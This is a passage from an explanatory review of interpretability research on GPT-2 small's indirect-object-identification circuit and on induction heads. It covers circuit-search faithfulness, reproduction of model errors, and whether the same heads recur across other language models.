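The searches find small parts of the model that preserve the preference for the right name, but their size depends on the search method, so high faithfulness doesn't single out one circuit. Zhang and colleagues picked the smallest EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits that scored at least 0.85 for faithfulness on separate prompts with single-prompt replacement. The EAP-IG circuit had about 25 times as many connections as the Edge Pruning circuit.

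A circuit's size also depends on how faithful researchers require it to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG on IOI with two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained adversarially for robustness. The two versions needed the same number of connections as each other at 80% faithfulness, and again at 85%. At 90%, the standard version needed 4,000 and the robust one 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The last few percentage points can therefore require far more connections than all the earlier ones. For this reason, MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit searches, scores circuits over a range of sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them.

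Judging a search by how much of a known circuit it recovers can also be misleading. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a short program, so the true algorithm is known. The transformer computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing that connection's value with one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so a search that uses such replacements leaves the connection out. Earlier researchers had counted this omission as a mistake because they had used zero ablation, which destroys the position information, to define the correct circuit. When the correct circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search, all three methods that Miller and colleagues tested recovered it perfectly.

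The same problem applies to IOI. If a search misses some of the 26 heads, the search may have failed, or its ablation may have changed the task being tested. This circuit also has a lot of redundancy, and searches that damage the model tend to miss part of any redundant pair, as Chen and colleagues pointed out.

### Can a model that has read the paper confirm it?

The AI agent that Haklay and colleagues built to label heads doesn't provide another independent check, because its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could already describe the IOI circuit. When they asked it about the circuit, it listed the heads by number, with their jobs, without running any experiment. The list was mostly right, but it added head 1.4, which is not in the published circuit, to the duplicate-token heads, and it put head 2.2 in both that group and the previous-token heads. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers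 against the published ones, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses and mostly avoided the published terms. Its labels were also imperfect, even though it could recite better ones.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them:

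$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The agent's accuracy dropped substantially once the noise level $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Noise should not have affected an agent that was only reciting, so this one did depend on the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly dropped, either because the agent filled in from memory what the noise had hidden or because the real pattern was still visible.

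The agent's agreement therefore adds little support for the labels and none for the choice of heads. Haklay and colleagues gave it a fixed list of 18 heads from the published circuit and asked only what each one does, so it couldn't have found that a head was missing or unnecessary.

Another of their tests is better evidence, because it doesn't use a language model's judgement. They swapped weights between two heads, once for the matrices that determine where a head attends and once for those that determine what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Two heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. They scored groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published IOI groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. This result supports dividing the heads into classes,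 though 0.21 is far from a clean separation, and the test doesn't check whether the circuit is complete.

### Repeating both names

If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should make its predictions worse. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the first mention of the two names and the sentence in which John gives something. As a control, they used the same passages with the extra sentence about John instead.

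| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The explanation therefore led to a correct prediction about new prompts, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. The three-step algorithm doesn't fully account for the result, however. Removing every repeated name leaves no name to output, yet the model still preferred the right one more than three-quarters of the time.

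Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone on such prompts. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention Mary twice and John twice, and their "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

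The model's performance fell with each extra "Mary", as expected. The circuit's performance fell very little, even though the circuit is supposed to carry out an algorithm that fails on these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". Everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", the test replaces their outputs with averages from prompts without repeated names, so the circuit gets no signal that "Mary" is repeated. Including these heads only at S2 therefore in effect determines which name the circuit avoids. In the whole model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to "John", and the name-mover heads then avoid that name. Nainani and colleagues call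 this "S2 hacking".

On standard prompts this doesn't distort the score, because only one name repeats and the model identifies it without help. On the variants, the high score reflects the experimenters' choice of position more than the model's ability.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the variants, they found the same heads. The new circuits also shared 92% (DoubleIO) and 85% (TripleIO) of their connections with the original, and the differences were extra connections from the added words. They conclude that the circuit generalises well. That is a fair description of which heads the model uses, but the three-step algorithm can't explain why the model usually gets DoubleIO prompts right.

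### 80% or 99.3%?

To test whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, we first need to define a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gets 99.3% of IOI prompts right, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%, but the two papers use different criteria for a correct answer.

The 99.3% comes from comparing only the two names' logits. For the 79.7%, the researchers let the model write three tokens, taking the most probable one each time, and required the first word to be exactly the right name. If the model continues "John gave a drink to" with "the", it fails this test, even if it ranks "Mary" far above "John". The 2026 paper describes its result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their paper reports no accuracy of this kind.

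The prompts differ as well. The 79.7% comes from 300 prompts with eight possible objects, one of which, "the keys", caused most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gave "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Without those 45 prompts, accuracy would have been 92.5%. Four further sets of 300 prompts brought the average to 83.3%, and "the keys" caused problems in all of them.

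Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation of the gap. They generated 100,000 new prompts and, like Wang and colleagues, compared only the two names. The model was right on 99.1% of the prompts.

### Right where the model is wrong

The remaining 0.9% are 884 prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers the repeated name. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between the names should make the same choice on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits on all 884, and on 10,000 prompts that the model gets right. With averages as replacements, the circuits agreed with the model this often:

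| Circuit | Where the model is right | Where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two possible answers, a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's mistake gives the right name. The 26-head circuit therefore gives the right name in about 85% of the cases the model gets wrong. These cases are so rare that they barely affect average faithfulness.

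Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the model's 884 errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by almost the same margin. The 26-head circuit kept 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the paired errors. The model's errors tend to be close calls, so an imprecise circuit could easily reverse them, but it should also reverse correct answers that were equally close. The circuit is therefore missing something that pulls the model towards the wrong name.

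The result depends on the ablation. When the ablation used values from single prompts, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%, so some of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes in general.

The rarity of errors can't fully explain why the automated searches miss them. On a set of difficult science questions from MIB, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the examples used for the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half the weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

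Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts. Starting from the 26-head circuit, they searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position, and kept 63. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount, with the same loss on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The 63 additions therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong, not just a general bias towards the repeated name. They also more than triple the number of head-position pairs, which makes the circuit much less compact.

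Much of that information comes from the object. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". For the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the choice of name largely by changing the signal from the S-inhibition heads. It isn't known which property of "bone" has this effect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also left the cause of failures with "the keys" unclear. It found a feature associated with cryptographic keys that was active on most of the failures, but removing the feature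 didn't restore the right answers.

The other missing influence comes from five first-layer heads, including 0.1 and 0.10, which change the vector at the right name, "Sara", and therefore the key that the name-mover heads match against. Wang and colleagues had not tested these keys. When Zhang and colleagues patched only the altered keys at that position into the original circuit, it reproduced the model's wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts. The name-mover heads attended less to the right name, and the negative name-mover heads attended more to it.

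## Do the same heads appear in other models?

Induction heads appear in almost every transformer researchers have checked, although models differ in how much they depend on a few of them. Findings about the heads in the name-prediction circuit replicate less well. Other models contain heads with the attention patterns of name-mover and S-inhibition heads, but disabling them can destroy performance on the task in one model and hardly affect it in another. Duplicate-token heads have barely been studied outside GPT-2 small.

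Finding "the same head" in another model can mean three things. The weakest claim is that some head behaves similarly, such as by attending from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. A stronger claim is that disabling the head impairs the model in a similar way. The strongest is that the whole circuit recurs, with the same kinds of head connected in the same way. Head numbers can't be used to match heads across separately trained models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

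### How many induction heads does a model need?

Prefix matching is easy to find. In the eight small models of *Reading Without a Reader*, the top scores were between 0.869 and 0.978. The MLP in the same layer mattered at least as much as the head, so a high score doesn't establish how much a model depends on the head.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested causal importance in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The three largest were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Each 256-token test sequence contained one pair of tokens, A B, surrounded by random filler, and ended with a second A. The model had to rank B above every other token in its vocabulary.

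Xu classed a head as an induction head if the ratio of its attention on B to its attention on an average other token was at least 50. A head can reach that ratio with only about 16% of its attention on B, if it spreads the rest evenly. (The paper's printed formula divides by an even share of attention instead, but that would cap the ratio at 255, and some published ratios are in the millions.) Xu then set the selected heads' outputs to zero and, in a separate experiment, did the same to heads that attend mainly to the previous token.

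| Accuracy on the final A | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Three or four induction heads removed | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Eight or nine previous-token heads removed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
| Random heads from the same layers removed | 4.40% | 2.20% | 1.30% |

The two-head account predicts these results, since induction heads can't find their target without previous-token heads. But the baselines are very low. OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000 sequences. The evidence is cleanest in Pythia 1B, where the two groups have no heads in common. In the other two models the groups overlap, so part of the damage in the previous-token experiment may come from removing induction heads directly.

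The controls also have problems. In OLMoE, removing random heads destroyed most of the ability too. The paper reports the same three control values for both experiments, although heads matched by layer and number should have differed between them. Removing random heads can also raise accuracy sharply. When Xu made nine random draws to match a larger group of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu could not work out which heads' removal let the model do so much better.

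The number of heads that had to be removed to eliminate induction differed between models. In OLMo 1B, removing two very selective heads caused almost all of the loss of induction. In Pythia-410M, removing three heads reduced accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and it took 11 to reach zero. An experimenter who removes the same number of heads from each model can therefore wrongly conclude that induction heads matter a lot in one model and little in another, when the second just has more of them.

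### Five heads, thirty heads or two directions

Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured the repetition gain, which is how much better a model predicts a sequence when it occurs again. Removing the five strongest induction heads cut this gain by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model. The smallest cut was in GPT-2 large. Five heads are a much smaller share of that model's 720 heads than of GPT-2 small's 144, so more induction heads probably remained.

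Elhage and colleagues had used a weight-based measure of composition on a few heads. To look for larger groups, Richard Wang computed it for every possible pair of components, including individual MLP neurons. If two components' matrices point in unrelated directions, the squared score averages $1/d$ before any correction for chance, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream (1/768 in GPT-2 small). Depending on the model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from the chance value, some above it and some below.

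Grouping strongly linked heads in GPT-2 small produced a community of 30 that contains the model's five strongest induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads. Removing all 30 eliminated 94.7% of the repetition gain. The grouping used only the weights, so it is independent evidence that the induction heads belong together. However, 30 heads are a fifth of the model's heads, and the result can't show that all of them take part in induction.

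The same scores identified two directions in the residual stream that many heads use. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of the induction ability in six models, the largest of which was Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The controls in GPT-Neo and Pythia-2.8B were weak, so the damage in those models may not be specific to these directions. Even where it is specific, the directions could carry something that induction needs without being part of the copying itself.

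### Watching induction build up through the layers

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, studied GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B without singling out any heads. The method is to shrink one token's vector slightly before the first layer and measure how much the vectors at later positions change:

$$x_i \rightarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,x_i, \qquad \text{response at position } j = \lVert x'_j - x_j\rVert$$

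Luick used a sequence of 64 random tokens written twice. Suppose the sequence begins A B. When a model that does induction reaches the second A, it uses the first B to predict that B comes next. Shrinking the first B should therefore have a strong effect at the second A, 63 positions later. A model that only detected repetition would respond at the second B, 64 positions later.

In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest response was initially 64 positions away and shifted to 63, mostly between about the 15th and 20th of the model's 26 layers. The same shift happened smoothly over the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but in Llama-3.2-3B the strongest response moved back and forth several times before settling. In Gemma, attention layers and MLPs contributed about equally to the final signal.

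The early response in Gemma was present after the first attention layer, so some first-layer heads must read from earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small do. Luick didn't identify those heads or test whether later heads use their output.

### The name-prediction circuit elsewhere

The best evidence that the whole IOI circuit can recur comes from the models most closely related to GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family.

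*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed IOI and other tasks over the course of training. Similar kinds of component appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads could stop performing a function during training and other heads could take it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

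A harder test is to compare models from different families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran 500 IOI prompts through the three models used in the induction experiments. All three scored the right name above the repeated one on at least 99.6% of prompts. In each model, Xu selected up to five name-mover candidates by their attention from the last token to the right name, and S-inhibition candidates by their attention from the last token to the repeated name. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the right name ranked first in the whole vocabulary.

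| Heads replaced by their average output | Pythia 1B (90.4% when intact) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. Removing random heads from the same layers gives a baseline for the last two rows. In OLMo, removing random heads instead of the name-mover candidates caused an average loss of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the 17-point loss from removing the candidates could be due to chance. The losses of 33, 32 and 18 points are well outside the usual range for random heads.

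Some of the differences come from the choice of measure. Removing the previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy by 26 points, but the model already ranked the right name above the repeated one almost every time. The gain must therefore have come from names outranking other words more often. Removing the S-inhibition candidates left OLMoE's accuracy unchanged but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, much as one would expect from GPT-2 small.

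Xu concludes that the name-mover candidates in Pythia 1B accompany the right answer without causing it, because the model did slightly better without them. There are at least two other explanations. Selecting heads by attention alone also picks up negative name-mover heads, and removing both kinds together could have little net effect. Backup heads could also have compensated. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly favoured the wrong name. That is a larger effect than removing either group alone would suggest, which fits better with the name-mover candidates being redundant than with their being irrelevant.

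The study therefore shows that the same attention patterns recur in these models and that their importance varies. Xu didn't test whether the name-mover candidates copy names or whether the S-inhibition candidates affect where the name-mover candidates attend, so the results don't establish that the models use different algorithms.

Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, and concludes that models of this size can't do IOI. But OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which is the same size, prefers the right name on about 99%. In the companion paper, Xu uses "GPT-2 124M" for a different model with the same design, trained on another dataset, and the low figure probably comes from that model.

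### Models that differ only in their random seed

Models from different families differ in training data, design and tokeniser all at once. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, removed most of these differences by comparing GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from a Stanford project. Those five share one training recipe and differ from each other only in the random seed. All six models choose the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts.

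The test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so that the right answer to one is "Mary" and to the other "John". He and colleagues took a set of heads $S$ and replaced their outputs at the last token with their outputs on the partner prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the partner's answer. If $\mu_S$ is the share of successes, the size of the smallest adequate set is:

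$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

Suppose the best single head succeeds 60% of the time, the best pair 88% and the best trio 93% (invented numbers). Reaching a threshold $\tau$ of 0.9 takes three heads, but reaching 0.85 takes only two.

At the 0.9 threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. He and colleagues checked all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs in every model, and found no sufficient pair in GPT-2 small and exactly one in each of the others. GPT-2 small had a different training recipe, so this difference isn't evidence about seeds. That evidence comes from the stricter threshold of 0.95, where some of the five models need two heads and others need three.

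These differences are real but small, and a count of heads exaggerates them because a tiny change in success rate can move a set across the threshold. In one of the five models, the count at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. Small samples of prompts make the problem worse. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, testing every candidate set on 100 prompts wrongly found a set that passed 38% of the time, compared with 16% of the time on 2,000 prompts.

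The count of two or three heads doesn't conflict with a circuit of 26, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that can do the task when every other head's output is replaced by its average, whereas He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and looked for the fewest heads whose swapped outputs redirect its answer. The second count can't include duplicate-token or induction heads, because the swap covers only the last token and in the circuit these heads act at the second occurrence of the name. The heads it does include need not be name-mover heads, since swapping the S-inhibition heads' outputs is enough to reverse the preference of GPT-2 small.

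He and colleagues then tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families. Their tests included IOI in a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test they recorded a claim such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9". They then swapped heads on fresh prompts until the evidence met a fixed standard that limited the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims across IOI, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. In these models too, a few heads at the last token can carry the answer, but the researchers didn't assign those heads to the classes of the IOI circuit.

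Seeds can make a larger difference when a task has several possible solutions. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a secret code stated earlier in the text. In one run, Xu's method picked out four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads had no effect. In the other five runs, the method picked out heads in the last three of the model's eight layers.

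The runs may be less distinct than that suggests. In one of the other five, removing the four late heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing instead the first-layer heads that had mattered in the first run lowered it to 25%. However, one of the paper's figures shows no effect when the heads that matter in one run are removed from the other. Xu concludes that both runs use those first-layer heads. But the control for the second run removed only late heads, so removing any four first-layer heads might do the same damage.

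Further training on similar text seems to change a model's induction heads much less than starting from a new seed does. When a 124-million-parameter model trained on one collection of English web pages was trained further on another, the same five heads met Xu's criterion for induction before and after.

### One head, several tasks

If a model reuses heads across tasks, a label from one task may describe only part of what a head does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied this in GPT-2 medium by comparing IOI with a task in which the model reads a short list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in the circuit for the colour task were also in the IOI circuit. The model was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task, but adjusting four middle-layer heads so that the circuit worked more as it does on IOI prompts raised accuracy to 93.7%. This much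 overlap suggests that the shared heads do something more general than handling names, such as selecting one of several candidates and copying it.

Xu's models also contain heads with more than one role. Head 12.14 in OLMoE is both the top name-mover candidate and one of the model's four induction heads. Head 12.8 in OLMo 1B is also both a name-mover candidate and an induction head. In GPT-2 small, name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 are also induction heads.

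Heads with the same attention pattern don't always contribute to the same tasks, however. In Pythia 1B, Xu looked for heads that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The five heads selected included induction head 7.0 but not the model's strongest induction head, 4.4. Removing the five lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing the induction heads as a group changed it by less than one point.

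Previous-token heads are the most widely used. In OLMoE, removing them did more harm than removing the heads selected for the task itself on three of Xu's four tasks:

| Task | Previous-token heads removed | Heads selected for the task removed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a later year | −6.0 points | −4.6 |
| Continuing a sequence of days, months or numbers | −57.6 | −1.7 |
| Recalling which of two people lives in which city | −37.6 | −9.2 |

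Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build such abilities on previous-token heads, but the evidence comes from one such model. Previous-token heads also mattered most on the city task in OLMo 1B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. Disabling these heads does heavy damage, but that doesn't show they are specific to these tasks, because recording which token came before is useful for most text.

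*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied induction heads in Llama-2-7B that Feucht and colleagues had found important for repeating sentences. It measured the heads' attention on sentences that list a country twice. The heads attended most to the earlier mention when the wording around the two mentions matched. They therefore behaved similarly on new text, but the experiment didn't disable them.

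### Shared directions instead of shared heads

Two models could do the same computation and divide it among their heads differently. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, therefore compared directions in the residual stream. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and collect the residual-stream vectors at one layer.
2. Calculate how sensitive the relevant output is to a small change in each direction.
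3. Keep the few directions in which the vectors vary a lot and the output is sensitive. Schiffman calls these the core.
4. Check that the model still does the task with only the core, and fails with only the rest.

Models can hold the same information in different places. Schiffman trained three one-layer models on sequences from a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after allowing for a change of coordinates, the values in the three cores correlated at about 0.99.

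Schiffman then studied six language models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. Reversing the vectors along that direction made the models write the wrong verb form.

This agreement is less surprising than it sounds. Singular or plural is a binary choice, and Schiffman searched for directions that affect a single number, the combined score of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was". A single direction is the simplest thing such a search could find in any model that does the task. The four-state process is similar, since three numbers determine the probabilities of four states.

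IOI is a better test because it has more than one step. In all six models, Schiffman found compact cores of several dimensions at two sites. A linear operator converts values at the first site into values at the second, and an operator from one model family also worked in another. This is evidence of a shared computation in models with up to 32 billion parameters, far more than any model in which anyone has tested the individual IOI heads. The result fits the finding in GPT-2 small that a few directions carry the signals between heads. But it doesn't show which heads write to the cores, or whether the other models have anything like duplicate-token or S-inhibition heads.

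### How large were the models?

Induction heads have been tested in much larger models than the other types have. For each type, the table gives the largest model in which published work has tested individual heads or groups of heads. Tests on larger models may exist, so these are minimum sizes.

| Head type | Behaviour measured | Heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Llama3-70B | InternLM2-20B |
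| Previous-token | OLMoE 1B-7B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| Name-mover | OLMoE 1B-7B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| S-inhibition | OLMoE 1B-7B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| Duplicate-token | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1B, in a mixed group |

The table leaves out OPT-66B because Bansal and colleagues didn't disable its induction heads as a group. It also leaves out the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model because He and colleagues didn't determine what kind of heads they had swapped. The entries for name-mover and S-inhibition heads depend on Xu's use of attention to select those heads.

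The entry for duplicate-token heads comes from one head, 0.2 in Pythia 1B. Xu found it on the city task, with prompts of the form "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in", where a name repeats. Removing it together with three induction heads and a head that attends to the current token lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 32.8%, which doesn't show how much head 0.2 contributed. Xu didn't test this head on IOI.

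Another of Xu's results suggests that strong duplicate-token heads may be uncommon. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ranked the heads in three models (124 million to 410 million parameters) by how much their output varied with the text over the course of training, then grouped the top 30 in each model by their main attention pattern. None of these heads attended mainly to an earlier copy of the current token. The ranking could have missed such heads, though, because a head that only signals that a token is a repeat may write nearly the same vector every time.

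Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models, because measuring attention or disabling a head requires access to the model's internals.
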